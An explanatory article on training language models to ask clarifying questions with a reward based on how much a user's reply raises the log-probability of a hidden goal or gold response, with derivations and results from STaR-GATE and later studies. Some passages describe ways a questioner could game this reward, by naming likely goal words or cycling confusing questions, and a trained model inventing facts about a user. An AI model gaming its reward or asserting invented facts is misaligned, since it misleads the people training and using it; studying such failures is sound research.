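# Rewarding clarifying questions by how much they raise the likelihood of a hidden goal or reference answer

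## What the reward measures and what it needs

A clarifying question asks a user for something that the original request left out. Language models can learn to ask better ones through reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's attempts a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. One reward for clarifying questions measures how much the user's answer raises the probability of a text hidden from the model, such as a statement of what the user really wants.

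*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe. The user may be vegetarian, or may love Neapolitan cooking and want a traditional lasagna, but the request is the same in both cases. A model that answers immediately has to guess, and will probably write something generic. Asking one question about diet would help a great deal.

### Why a model has little reason to ask

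Chat models have tended not to ask clarifying questions, which is usually attributed to their training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators read a conversation and rank several candidates for the model's next reply, and training pushes the model toward the replies they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that an annotator who judges a single turn can hardly tell what a clarifying question would have led to, and may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) adds that such annotators seldom see clarifying questions, because those conversations take several turns by definition. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give much the same explanation.

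Zhang, Knox and Choi offer this as speculation, but their experiment gives it some support. They ranked replies by how well the model answered after one more exchange with a simulated user and trained on those rankings instead. F1, a measure of how well the model's answers match the expected ones, rose by 4 to 5% across three base models.

Measurements of older models show how rarely they asked. In logs of real chats, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that assistants clarified users' instructions 2% of the time, while users clarified assistants' outputs 6% of the time. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 among them, 1,000 trivia-style questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models caught 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt simply posed the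 question, even the models most inclined to ask did so only about 5% of the time. (The recognition figure flatters the models a little, since many of them also called clear questions ambiguous.)

Assistants have since become more likely to ask before recommending something, according to *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They still ask inconsistently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on tasks in which the goal, the context or a constraint was vague or missing. Each model was run in four harnesses, meaning the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools. On average, the models asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. Rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so training is only part of what determines whether a system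 asks.

Not asking for clarification could lead to errors. When the instructions left out a constraint, the systems still finished 77.5% of the tasks, and every finished run broke the constraint.

### The four parts of a training run

A run that rewards questions by likelihood has four parts:

- The **questioner** is the model in training. It receives the user's request and the conversation so far.
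- The **simulated user** is a second language model that plays the user. Its prompt contains the **hidden goal**, which is what the user really wants, and it replies to the questioner. People could play this role, but training takes far too many conversations for that to be practical.
- The **target text** is a fixed piece of writing that reflects the hidden goal.
- The **scoring model** is a language model that supplies the probability of the target text.

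The simulated user has access to the hidden goal, but the questioner does not. The reward program gives the scoring model the target text to compute its probability, conditioned only on the conversation. If the hidden goal were also in the context, the target would be probable from the start, and no question could raise its probability much.

The simulated user should also answer only what it is asked, because if it reveals the whole goal in response to any question, every question looks equally good. After training, a real person replaces the simulated user, and the target text and scoring model are no longer needed.

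### From a reply to a reward

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it. That product is tiny for a long text, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a gain of 0.69 nats means the probability has doubled.

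To score a fixed text, the program feeds it to the model and records the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it, even if the model would have written a different token. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

The **likelihood gain** is the log-probability of the target text with the user's reply in context, minus its log-probability without that reply. In an invented example, the target text is two tokens, "vegan pasta". Before any question, the scoring model gives "vegan" a probability of 0.04 and "pasta" a probability of 0.5 after "vegan", so the whole target has probability 0.02. The questioner asks about dietary restrictions, and the simulated user replies, "I don't eat meat, eggs or dairy." The probability of "vegan" rises to 0.20 and that of "pasta" stays at 0.5, so the target now has probability 0.10. The gain is ln 0.10 − ln 0.02 = ln 5, or about 1.61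 nats, and all of it comes from "vegan", the only token whose probability the reply changed.

Suppose the questioner had asked, "Is there anything else I should know?" and the simulated user had said, "No, that's all." The probability of the target would have stayed near 0.02 and the gain near 0. A reply can have a negative gain if it adds irrelevant text that makes the target slightly harder to predict.

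Training needs many such scores. A **rollout** is one sampled dialogue, or one sampled question with its reply, and the program usually samples several from the same starting point. Each rollout's **group-relative advantage** is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, usually divided by the group's spread. Suppose four questions about the pasta earn gains of 1.61, 0.69, 0 and −0.10 nats. Their mean is 0.55, so their advantages before dividing by the spread are 1.06, 0.14, −0.55 and −0.65. The update makes the first two questions more likely and the last two less likely. If all four had earned the same gain, however large, their advantages would be zero and the questioner would learn nothing from them.

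The idea of valuing a question by its answer is older than chat models. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, ranked questions about posts on technical help forums by the expected value of perfect information. They multiplied the probability of each possible answer by the usefulness of the post with that answer added, then summed the results. By this measure, someone with a problem setting environment variables in Ubuntu should be asked "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" before any question about the wifi card. *STaR-GATE* applied the idea to training chat models. It measured usefulness by the probability of a good response and used a simulated user's replies instead of a list of possible answers.

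### Judges and final success as alternatives

An alternative is to have another language model grade each question. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both rewards on the same small questioner, which helped an agent handle simulated customer-service requests. Their judge read the conversation and a list of candidate questions, then ranked the questions and scored each from 0 to 10. They trained the questioner only on retail tasks.

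On new retail tasks, the agent succeeded 18.3% of the time whichever reward was used to train the questioner. On airline tasks, it succeeded 17.3% of the time with the questioner trained on likelihood gain and 8.0% with the one trained on the judge's scores. It succeeded 14.3% of the time with no questioner, so the judge-trained questions lowered its success rate. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so the gap between the two rewards is about five tasks. The judge also wasn't shown the users' replies, and might have done better with them.

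Still, a question can look good without drawing out anything useful, and people's approval can mislead too. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, and planted a mistake in two of the three responses each person received. Those who first answered two clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones with mistakes, so satisfaction alone would be a poor reward for asking. The likelihood gain needs no grader of either kind, since it depends only on how the reply changes the probability of the target text.

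Another option is to reward only final success. A program checks the answer at the end of the dialogue and gives the whole dialogue one score. This ties the reward to what the user cares about, but if the model asked three questions before answering, a single score doesn't show which ones helped. The likelihood gain can be used to score each question as soon as its reply comes in.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested how much the likelihood gain helps. They trained questioners on financial questions with a reward for the final answer, a bonus for asking when the query was ambiguous, and the likelihood gain. Then they trained again without the gain. For a model of 7 billion parameters, F1 on the queries where the model asked a question fell from 0.768 to 0.700. For a model of 3 billion parameters, it fell to nearly zero, even though the model still asked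 about as often. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller drop deserves some caution. Both versions kept the reward for the final answer, so the result supports adding the gain to that reward but doesn't show whether the gain could replace it.

Outcome rewards can be graded rather than just right or wrong. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) remove some of the details from a thorough description of an image and let the questioner ask about what is missing. A judge model then checks how many of the removed details appear in the questioner's final description. In a study with 76 people, a questioner trained this way helped them match reference images more closely, and with fewer questions, than the untrained model did.

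That is better evidence of usefulness to real people than a rise in probability could be. The method needs a list of details, a yes-or-no check for each, and a judge to run the checks, and it still gives the dialogue only one score, at the end. The likelihood gain needs only a target text, a simulated user, and a scoring model whose token probabilities the program can read.

### Three target texts and three weak points

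Someone still has to supply the target text, and each of the three published training runs used a different kind. Andukuri and colleagues use a **gold response**, a full-length reply that GPT-4 wrote after reading a profile of the user. Deng and colleagues use the hidden goal, such as a customer's wish to exchange size 6 black sneakers for size 10 gray leather ones and settle the exchange with a particular gift card. Li and colleagues use a **gold answer**, a short correct answer from a dataset, such as 73,260 for a company's operating loss carryforward at the end of 2019.

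All three versions share some weak points, including the choice of scoring model. A **frozen scorer** keeps its weights fixed, so the same dialogue earns the same gain throughout training. A **live scorer** uses the questioner's own current weights, so the scoring changes with every update.

The reward also relies on a single reference answer. If the target is a recipe for vegan pasta with chickpeas, a question that leads to an equally good recipe with mushrooms may receive little reward.

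Finally, the reward depends on wording as well as meaning. In the invented example, the reply about meat, eggs and dairy earned 1.61 nats. If the simulated user had answered with the exact words "vegan pasta", the reply would have conveyed hardly any more information, but it could have raised the target's probability close to 1, for a gain of up to 3.91 nats.

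## Computing the likelihood gain

Once the simulated user has replied, the program computes the reward in five steps:

1. It builds two contexts for the scoring model. Both contain the dialogue up to the question, and one also contains the user's reply.
2. It appends the target text to each context and records the log-probability of every target token.
3. It adds up the log-probabilities in each context and subtracts the total without the reply from the total with it.
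4. It divides the difference by the number of tokens in the target, so that long targets don't earn more just for being long.
5. It clips the result, so that one extreme value can't dominate an update.

The wording just before the target matters because dialogues rarely continue with a summary of what the customer wants. Without a lead-in, a statement of the goal would be improbable in both contexts, whatever the customer had replied. Deng and colleagues therefore ask the scoring model for a summary of the user's hidden profile and intent, and end both contexts with the heading "User Intent Summary:". In *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of reward for search agents, which look things up instead of asking a user. They wrap the gold answer in the tags and lead-in sentence that the agent uses for its own answers.

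Scoring takes little compute because the model generates no text. Wang and colleagues append one copy of the answer for each turn and restrict which turns each copy can attend to, so a single pass scores the whole dialogue. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), who also train search agents, report in *IG-Search* that scoring adds about 6.4% to training time.

Not everyone follows steps 4 and 5. Deng and colleagues divide by length but don't clip. Li and colleagues define the gain over the whole answer, without dividing, and clip it to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats, so any reply that multiplies the answer's probability by 7.4 or more earns the maximum. A gain of 0.65 is therefore a much bigger change in Deng and colleagues' units, where it is the average per token, than in Li and colleagues', where it is the total for the answer.

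Liang and colleagues process the gain more heavily, shrinking values above 3 nats per token, multiplying negative values by 0.1, and setting values between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. One of their examples shows why small values are unreliable. A model that already knew when the Eiffel Tower was completed searched for the year and retrieved a correct passage that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The gain was −0.24 because the extra year made "1889" slightly less probable. When they stopped zeroing small values, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks fell from 0.430 to 0.416. Leaving negative values at full size lowered it to 0.391 because the agent learned to avoid searching.

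### A worked case

Deng and colleagues report the numbers for two questions asked at the same point in a dialogue with the customer who wants to exchange black sneakers for gray leather ones and pay with a particular gift card. One question is whether she still wants the gray pair in size 10, and she confirms that she does. The other is how she wants to pay, and her reply describes both pairs of shoes and gives the gift card's number.

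| Context | Average log-probability per token | Equivalent probability per token | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue so far | −3.2649 | 3.8% | |
| With the redundant question and reply | −3.3193 | 3.6% | −0.05 |
| With the payment question and reply | −2.6153 | 7.3% | +0.65 |

Each probability is e raised to the average log-probability of the goal's tokens, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The question about payment nearly doubled this probability. Asking nothing gets a reward of exactly zero, because the two contexts being compared are identical. The redundant question did slightly worse than that, with a small negative reward.

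The goal is about 60 tokens long if each digit is one token, so the average gain per token from the payment question adds up to roughly 39 nats over the whole goal. Learning all seven digits of the gift card's number would account for about 16 of those nats if the scoring model had given each digit a probability of one in ten. Unless the model was doing worse than chance on the digits, the remaining 23 nats came from other tokens, such as the words "gift card" and the description of the old shoes.

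### What the gain measures

Deng and colleagues relate their reward to a standard quantity in information theory. Write G for the hidden goal, x for the dialogue so far, Q for the question and A for the reply. Leaving aside the division by length, the reward is

$$R = \log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x).$$

By Bayes' rule, learning the reply multiplies the probability of the goal by the same factor as learning the goal would multiply the probability of the reply:

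$$\frac{P(G \mid x, Q, A)}{P(G \mid x, Q)} = \frac{P(A \mid x, Q, G)}{P(A \mid x, Q)}.$$

Taking logarithms and substituting into the reward gives two terms:

$$R = \log \frac{P(A \mid x, Q, G)}{P(A \mid x, Q)} + \log \frac{P(G \mid x, Q)}{P(G \mid x)}.$$

The second term is zero if the question alone gives no information about the goal. The gain then equals the pointwise mutual information between the reply and the goal. It compares how likely this reply is from a user with this goal to how likely it is from users in general.

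Suppose that one in ten people who ask for a pasta recipe is vegan, and that everyone answers truthfully. If the questioner asks "Are you vegan?", a vegan will certainly say yes, compared with a tenth of all users. The ratio of these probabilities is 10, so the reward is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. A reply that every user would give, such as "No, that's all", has a ratio of 1, so its reward is zero.

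Averaging the pointwise value over all the goals a user might have, and all the replies, gives the **expected information gain**. This is the expected drop in uncertainty about the goal:

$$I(G; A \mid Q, x) = H(G \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[H(G \mid x, Q, A)\right],$$

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It's the quantity one would really want a questioner to maximise, since the questioner doesn't know the goal when it asks. Deng and colleagues call it intractable to compute directly, because it requires a sum over every possible goal and reply.

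The pointwise value and the average can rank questions differently. "Are you vegan?" gains 2.30 nats when the user is vegan but only 0.11 when the user isn't, which averages 0.33 nats over all users. A question that splits users in half, perhaps about whether they have an oven, gains 0.69 nats for every user. The oven question has the higher average, but "Are you vegan?" scores higher in a group of rollouts whose simulated user is vegan. All the rollouts in a group share one hidden goal, so a single group can reward a lucky guess. Training accounts for the average only by covering many users who make similar requests and want different things.

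### Where the derivation breaks down

Deng and colleagues drop the second term on the grounds that the user's intent is fixed before anyone asks a question. That would be enough for an ideal reasoner, because the questioner has read only the dialogue, so its question can't tell someone who has read the same dialogue anything more about the goal. But language models often assign a higher probability to a word that has just appeared in the context, so a question that mentions vegan food can make "vegan" more probable before the user has replied.

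The derivation also requires the scoring model's probabilities to satisfy Bayes' rule. The model computes P(G | x) and P(G | x, Q, A) from two different prompts, and its training doesn't guarantee that these are consistent with the probabilities it would give to replies.

The redundant question about the sneakers shows that at least one of these assumptions fails in practice. Its reward of −0.05 per token comes to about −3.3 nats over 60 tokens. If both assumptions held, the customer's reply would be about 26 times less likely from someone with her goal than from customers in general, even though she only confirmed what she wanted. Deng and colleagues more plausibly attribute the drop to the extra text in the context.

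So the gain is better understood as how much one particular model's prediction improves. Li and colleagues connect their gain to predictive V-information, which measures how much information a given kind of model can extract from some evidence, rather than how much the evidence contains in principle. Liang and colleagues note that their version isn't strictly an information gain, although a positive value still means the evidence helped.

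### Removing the whole exchange or only the reply

The context without the reply can leave out two different things. Deng and colleagues remove the question and the reply together. Li and colleagues remove only the reply and leave the question in place, unanswered. Their gain is

$$\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x, Q, \varnothing),$$

where ∅ marks the missing reply and G is now their gold answer.

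In an invented example, the target is again "vegan pasta", with a probability of 0.02 before the questioner asks "Would you like a vegan pasta?" The question alone raises the probability to 0.08, because the target's words are now in the context, and the reply "Yes, please" raises it to 0.40. If the baseline omits the whole exchange, the gain is ln(0.40/0.02), or 3.00 nats. If the baseline omits only the reply, the gain is ln(0.40/0.08), or 1.61 nats. The difference of 1.39 nats comes from the question's wording.

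If the user had replied "I don't mind" and the probability had stayed at 0.08, the question would still have received a reward of 1.39 nats under Deng and colleagues' baseline and nothing under Li and colleagues'. The questioner can't see the target, but it can name goals that are common in training, or list several options in one question so that the right words are likely to be among them. Using the goal's words doesn't always raise its likelihood, though. The redundant question about the sneakers repeated "gray", "leather" and "size 10" from the goal and still had a slightly negative gain, probably because those words were already in the dialogue.

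Removing only the reply looks like the better choice for this reason, but it leaves an odd context in which a question has no answer. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, replace the reply with "No information found." They measure how much the user's feedback changed the probability of the agent's own next action, instead of the probability of a hidden target. They prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the feedback and the action if the baseline is an average over all the feedback the agent might have received. A fixed placeholder only approximates that average, but they found their method works about equally well with different placeholders.

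Liang and colleagues tested the choice of baseline on their search agents. Average accuracy was 0.430 when they replaced the retrieved documents with random ones from other questions, and 0.414 when they used the lowest-ranked results for the same query. Leaving the space empty gave 0.403, the same as training with no gain reward. They attribute the empty baseline's failure to length, since the two contexts then differ in size and layout as well as in information. That problem should be milder for clarifying questions, because Li and colleagues' simulated user keeps its replies under 20 words, whereas a search returns several documents.

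### When the baseline makes no difference

In some training runs the choice hardly matters, because the baseline cancels. Let a group contain n questions, all asked at the same point in the same dialogue. Write s_k for the target's log-probability after question k and its reply, and b for its log-probability with the whole exchange removed. Since b depends only on the earlier dialogue, it is the same for every question. The rewards are r_k = s_k − b, and their mean is the mean of the s values minus b. The advantage before dividing by the spread is therefore

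$$r_k - \bar{r} = (s_k - b) - (\bar{s} - b) = s_k - \bar{s}.$$

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the spread either, so the program could skip the baseline and train on the raw log-probability with the same result. The baseline also makes no difference to best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n dialogues and trains the model to imitate it, because subtracting b from every s_k doesn't change which one is largest.

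A rollout that asks nothing has a gain of zero, which corresponds to a raw score of b. If the program gives it a raw score of zero instead, asking nothing scores higher than any question, because log-probabilities are negative. Deng and colleagues trained a version without the baseline, and it performed worse. The baseline can't change how questions compare with each other, which implies that the difference came from the handling of rollouts that asked nothing, or from chance.

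Constant multipliers also cancel when the program divides by the group's spread. Every rollout in the group has the same target, so dividing the gain by the target's length has no effect within the group. This division still matters if the program clips the gain or adds it to another reward before computing the advantage.

Li and colleagues' baseline doesn't cancel, because each context keeps its own question. A baseline also doesn't cancel at the second or third question of a longer dialogue, when the rollouts in a group have already diverged.

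### Adding up several questions

When a dialogue contains several questions, the program can compare the target's log-probability after each reply with its value after the previous one. Wang and colleagues do this, as does *CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents that read evidence over several turns. If s₀ is the log-probability before any question and s_T the one after the last reply, the gains add up to

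$$(s_1 - s_0) + (s_2 - s_1) + \dots + (s_T - s_{T-1}) = s_T - s_0.$$

When the gains are added up over a dialogue, the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last. If three replies raise the probability of the target from 0.02 to 0.10, leave it at 0.10, and then raise it to 0.40, the gains are 1.61, 0 and 1.39 nats. Their sum is 3.00 nats, the same as the gain from a single question that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.40. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) value this property because it prevents an agent from raising its total by padding the dialogue with useless turns.

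Gains that remove only the reply don't have to add up to the total gain. Each one starts from the probability after an unanswered question, which may be higher or lower than it was before the question. When the questioner guessed "vegan pasta", the sum fell short of the total by 1.39 nats. The sum can also exceed the total. Suppose a confusing question lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.05, and the reply brings it back to 0.10. The reply earns 0.69 nats even though the probability hasn't risen overall, and in principle a questioner could collect that reward repeatedly. Li and colleagues limit this by allowing at most three questions and penalising any question about a query that was already clear.

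Later processing can distort the sum of the gains even when the raw gains add up correctly. Wang and colleagues subtract the group's mean gain from every turn's gain before updating the model. A turn with zero gain is then penalized if the mean is positive and rewarded if it is negative.

Tao and colleagues also argue that equal gains can represent unequal progress. Raising the average log-probability from −5.1 to −5.0 leaves the answer almost as improbable as before, while raising it from −0.2 to −0.1 halves the remaining gap to certainty, which is at zero. They therefore reward the logarithm of the ratio of the old gap to the new one. Halving the gap gives a reward of 0.69 regardless of the starting point, and the rewards still add up across turns. The payment question would have earned about 0.22 on this scale. The same 0.65-nat rise would have earned about 2.0 if it had taken the average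 from −0.75 to −0.10. This reward makes sense for a short answer that the model can eventually predict almost with certainty. It fits a long goal or gold response less well, because much of the wording would stay unpredictable even if the user had explained everything.

### Logarithms, probabilities and averages

The reward could also use the target's probability directly, without the logarithm. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares the options in experiments that reward reasoning rather than clarifying questions. The model reads a problem, writes its reasoning, and earns a reward based on how probable the reference answer is after that reasoning.

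They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers, Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long answers, and NuminaProof contains proofs. The table gives the results for Llama. Accuracy is the share of problems solved when the model always picks its most probable next token. Perplexity is e raised to the negative average log-probability of the reference answer, so lower is better.

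| Reward | MATH accuracy | DeepScaleR accuracy | NuminaProof perplexity | Alpaca perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.1% | 10.1% | 3.62 | 3.85 |
| Right or wrong | 42.7% | 28.6% | | |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 32.4% | 3.04 | 2.56 |
| Average log-probability per token | 43.7% | 32.2% | 3.06 | 2.57 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 31.8% | 3.62 | 4.84 |
| Average probability per token | 44.0% | 30.8% | 3.05 | 2.59 |
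| Imitating the answers, no reasoning | 14.4% | 9.9% | 3.04 | 2.56 |

On short answers, the choice of reward makes little difference to accuracy. On long answers, plain probability fails. With Llama, it left perplexity on proofs unchanged and raised it on Alpaca. Qwen's results were similar, except that plain probability helped a little on Alpaca, lowering perplexity from 4.04 to 3.66, while the other three rewards lowered it to about 2.45.

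The sneaker exchange shows why. The whole 60-token goal had a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁵ before the payment question and about 10⁻⁶⁸ after it. The reply made the goal about 10¹⁷ times more probable, but the difference between the two probabilities is still effectively zero. The difference between their logarithms is 39 nats. Dividing by the group's spread could in theory magnify such tiny differences, but programs usually add a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, and that constant would be so much larger than the differences that the result would stay near zero.

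The success of log-probability on long answers is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. With that reward, the models almost entirely stopped reasoning. On proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, and its perplexity matched that of a model trained only to imitate the answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' updates also train the model directly to predict the reference answer, which may explain all of the improvement. A questioner doesn't get this direct training. Deng and colleagues, for instance, use the gain only as a score and never train the questioner to write the goal. The experiments therefore give a good reason to avoid plain probability for long targets, but they don't show that log-probability teaches a model to ask good questions.

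They also don't settle whether to average log-probabilities or probabilities, which gave similar results on long answers. The two averages can reward different replies. Suppose one reply raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.06 and another raises a different token's from 0.90 to 0.95. Both add the same amount to the average probability, but the first adds 1.79 nats to the total log-probability and the second only 0.05. Clarifying questions are meant to bring out details that were hard to predict, such as a gift card number, which favours the logarithm. The average probability is less affected by one unlikely synonym in the target, and the training method RLPR uses it partly for that reason.

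## Using a gold response as the target

The method began with STaR-GATE, in which the target text is a complete answer to the user's request. Andukuri and colleagues combined two earlier methods, GATE and STaR. In GATE (generative active task elicitation), a language model asks open-ended questions to find out what a user wants. STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner) has a model attempt problems, keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trains the model on it. STaR-GATE does the same with conversations. But a request like "What must I do to prepare for a job interview?" has no single correct answer to check against, so Andukuri and colleagues used the probability of a gold response to tell which conversations had gone well.

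### Profiles, requests and gold responses

GPT-4 wrote 110 short profiles of imaginary users. One of them, Zara, is an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes who grew up sailing in Croatia. The requests are 550 questions from a public dataset, on subjects such as job interviews, car leases and learning Spanish. Andukuri and colleagues set aside 10 profiles and 50 requests for testing and split the rest into two halves, each with 50 profiles and 250 requests. Pairing every profile with every request within each part gives 12,500 pairs in each half and 500 in the test set, or 25,500 in total.

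GPT-4 read the profile and request in each pair and wrote an answer of at most ten sentences, without seeing any conversation. Zara's gold response for the interview question includes advice to brush up on her latest research and to check her internet connection, since an interview from the mountains would probably be online.

GPT-4 was instructed to use the person's background only where it helped. That should make a gold response a better target than the profile itself, because a question about Zara's family could reveal much of her profile without changing the advice. GPT-4 didn't follow the instruction strictly. For example, Zara's interview advice also mentions the sailing and the letters.

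### One round of training

The questioner was Mistral 7B Instruct, and the simulated user was Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a larger model from the same company. A round of training goes as follows:

1. For each of the 12,500 pairs in one half of the training data, the questioner holds ten conversations with the simulated user, each with one to three questions.
2. The original Mistral model, as it was before any of this training, computes the log-probability of the gold response after each conversation.
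3. The program keeps the conversation with the highest score and discards the other nine.
4. The current questioner reads the kept conversation and writes its own answer to the request.
5. Training starts again from the original model and teaches it to produce the kept questions and the answer. The user's replies stay in the context, but the model doesn't learn to write them.

The next round repeats this with the new questioner and the other half of the data. Because training restarts from the original weights each round, no questioner has trained on the requests or users used in the next round. Andukuri and colleagues ran three rounds.

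Write g for the gold response, x for the request, s₁ to s₁₀ for the ten conversations, and P₀ for the original model's probabilities. The selection in step 3 is then

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \{s_1, \dots, s_{10}\}} \log P_0(g \mid x, s).$$

There is no subtraction here, but a baseline wouldn't change which conversation wins. The original Mistral model acts as a frozen scorer.

This kind of selection is simple and stable, but it uses the scores crudely. The best of the ten conversations becomes training data even if all ten are poor. Conversations are also selected whole, so if the chosen one contains one excellent question and two pointless ones, the model learns to imitate all three. Li and colleagues say the main difference between STaR-GATE and their own method is that STaR-GATE does not credit questions individually.

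STaR-GATE also doesn't teach a model when to ask. The prompt forbids the questioner to answer during the conversation and threatens it with a $2,000 charge if it does. The program sets the number of questions, splitting the conversations evenly among one, two and three so that the model doesn't adapt to a single length. The model can still learn which questions to ask and how to use the replies.

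### How much of the rise is specific to the user

After each round, Andukuri and colleagues measured the log-probability of the gold responses for the 500 test pairs, always under the original model. They compared four conditions:

| Condition | What the scoring model reads before the gold response |
|---|---|
| Negative control | The request alone |
| Positive control | The request and the user's full profile |
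| Matched conversation | The request and a conversation with this user |
| Mismatched conversation | The request and a conversation with a different test user |

The negative control shows how predictable the gold response is before the questioner asks anything, and the positive control shows roughly how predictable it could become if the questioner learned everything about the user. The likelihood gain for the whole dialogue is the difference between the gold response's likelihood given the matched conversation and its likelihood in the negative control.

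A dialogue can raise the probability of a gold response without revealing anything particular to the user. Talking about interviews makes words about interviews more likely. The conversation also leads the model to expect a personal answer that addresses the user as "you", which may help too. The mismatched conversation controls for these effects. It comes from a different user with the same request, so it keeps the general benefits but changes the personal details. Any advantage of the matched conversation should therefore come from information about this user.

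The score for matched conversations rose with each round. The score for mismatched conversations was much lower, but it rose too. Andukuri and colleagues had expected this, because the profiles overlap. June, who owns a small bistro in Brooklyn, loves music and art. Reece, a semi-retired criminal profiler, likes vintage jazz and is learning to cook Creole food. So a questioner that gets better at drawing out June's interests will also turn up details that fit Reece's gold response.

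So part of the improvement in the matched score isn't specific to the user. The selection step can't separate out that part, so it may choose a conversation partly for details that would have improved the score for almost anyone's gold response. Liang and colleagues' best baseline for search agents uses random documents from other questions, which builds a similar control into the reward. STaR-GATE uses its control only for evaluation.

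The control conversation with June leaves out Reece's details but adds June's. Those added details, such as the bistro, may make Reece's gold response less likely under the model than it would be with no details at all, so the gap between the two conditions probably overstates how much the right details add.

### Whether the answers improved

A higher score for the gold response is useful only if the assistant's own answers get better. In a test of this, the trained model and the original model each talked with the simulated user and then answered the request. GPT-4 read the user's profile and both answers, with the answers in random order, and chose the one that better suited the user's background and preferences.

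The trained model won 72% of these comparisons after two rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first. Each win rate is based on about 300 comparisons, so it is uncertain by 5 or 6 percentage points either way, and 72% is well above chance. The original model also asked questions, because its prompt required it to, so the result measures better questions and better use of the replies, not how much asking helps compared with answering immediately.

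On Zara's interview question, for example, the original model asked about the role, the industry and the company's culture, then gave ten fairly standard tips, such as dressing professionally and bringing copies of her résumé. The trained model also asked about her strengths and weaknesses. The simulated user replied that she sometimes struggles to express herself in non-technical language, and the trained model's first tip was to practise explaining complex ideas simply.

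That is a good use of a reply, but the struggle with plain language, the most useful detail the question brought out, isn't in Zara's profile. The simulated user made it up. GPT-4 wrote the gold response from the profile alone, so its advice has nothing to do with plain language, and this detail can have done little to raise the response's probability, and with it the reward.

The trained model's question also combined several questions, about her background, her industry, her strengths and weaknesses, and what attracted her to the employer. The reward doesn't discourage this. A longer question draws out more details in the same number of turns, and with a simulated user, no person has to do the extra work of answering.

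Andukuri and colleagues also changed the simulated user at test time, to see whether the questioner had only adapted to Mixtral. With Mistral 7B as the user, the win rate after two rounds was 65%. With Gemma 7B, it peaked at 62% after one round. The skill transfers to other simulated users with some loss, though the smaller models may also have been worse at simulating a user. Andukuri and colleagues suggest training with several simulated users.

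The writer of the gold response seems to need information about the user, but doesn't seem to need to be a stronger model than the questioner. In an exploratory run, Llama 3 8B acted as the questioner and the simulated user, and also wrote the gold responses. After one round of training, it won 65% of comparisons against the untrained version, compared with 66% when GPT-4 wrote the gold responses. This makes it less likely that the questioner was learning from GPT-4's superior writing instead of from information about the user.

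These are all comparisons between models. In the main experiment, GPT-4 wrote the profiles and the gold responses and also judged the results, so the judgments probably reflect the same standard for a personal answer as the gold responses used in training. The test set has only ten users, and no real person took part.

### Better questions without better answers

The most informative results come from variants of the method. The table shows the likelihood of the gold response after the questioner's conversations and the win rate against the original model, where 50% means no difference.

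| Version | Likelihood of gold response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train on questions and the model's own answers (STaR-GATE) | Rises | 72% after two rounds |
| Train on questions only | Rises slightly less | Falls over the rounds |
| Train on questions and gold responses | Rises slightly more | Falls, then settles at 50% |
| STaR-GATE's conversations, original model answers | Same conversations as STaR-GATE | 57% after two rounds, 50% after three |

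A model trained only on questions loses the ability to answer. After Zara answered a question about her background, this model should have given her advice, but it asked how she planned to present her research experience, which projects she would like to discuss, and how she meant to bring up sailing. These questions still raised the probability of the gold response, but they would have been useless to a user.

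Training on the gold responses doesn't fix this, even though they are the best answers available. GPT-4 wrote them from the full profile, so they contain facts that never came up in the conversation. A model trained on them learns to state personal facts it has no evidence for. One such model called Zara a writer and recommended that she practise with her pet python, Nimbus. Zara isn't a writer, and her profile doesn't mention a snake.

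STaR-GATE avoids both problems by training on answers that the previous round's questioner wrote from the conversation alone. Those answers can only draw on what the user has revealed, and training on them also stops the model from asking questions endlessly. Andukuri and colleagues call this regularization, meaning it keeps the model's answers close to what they were before.

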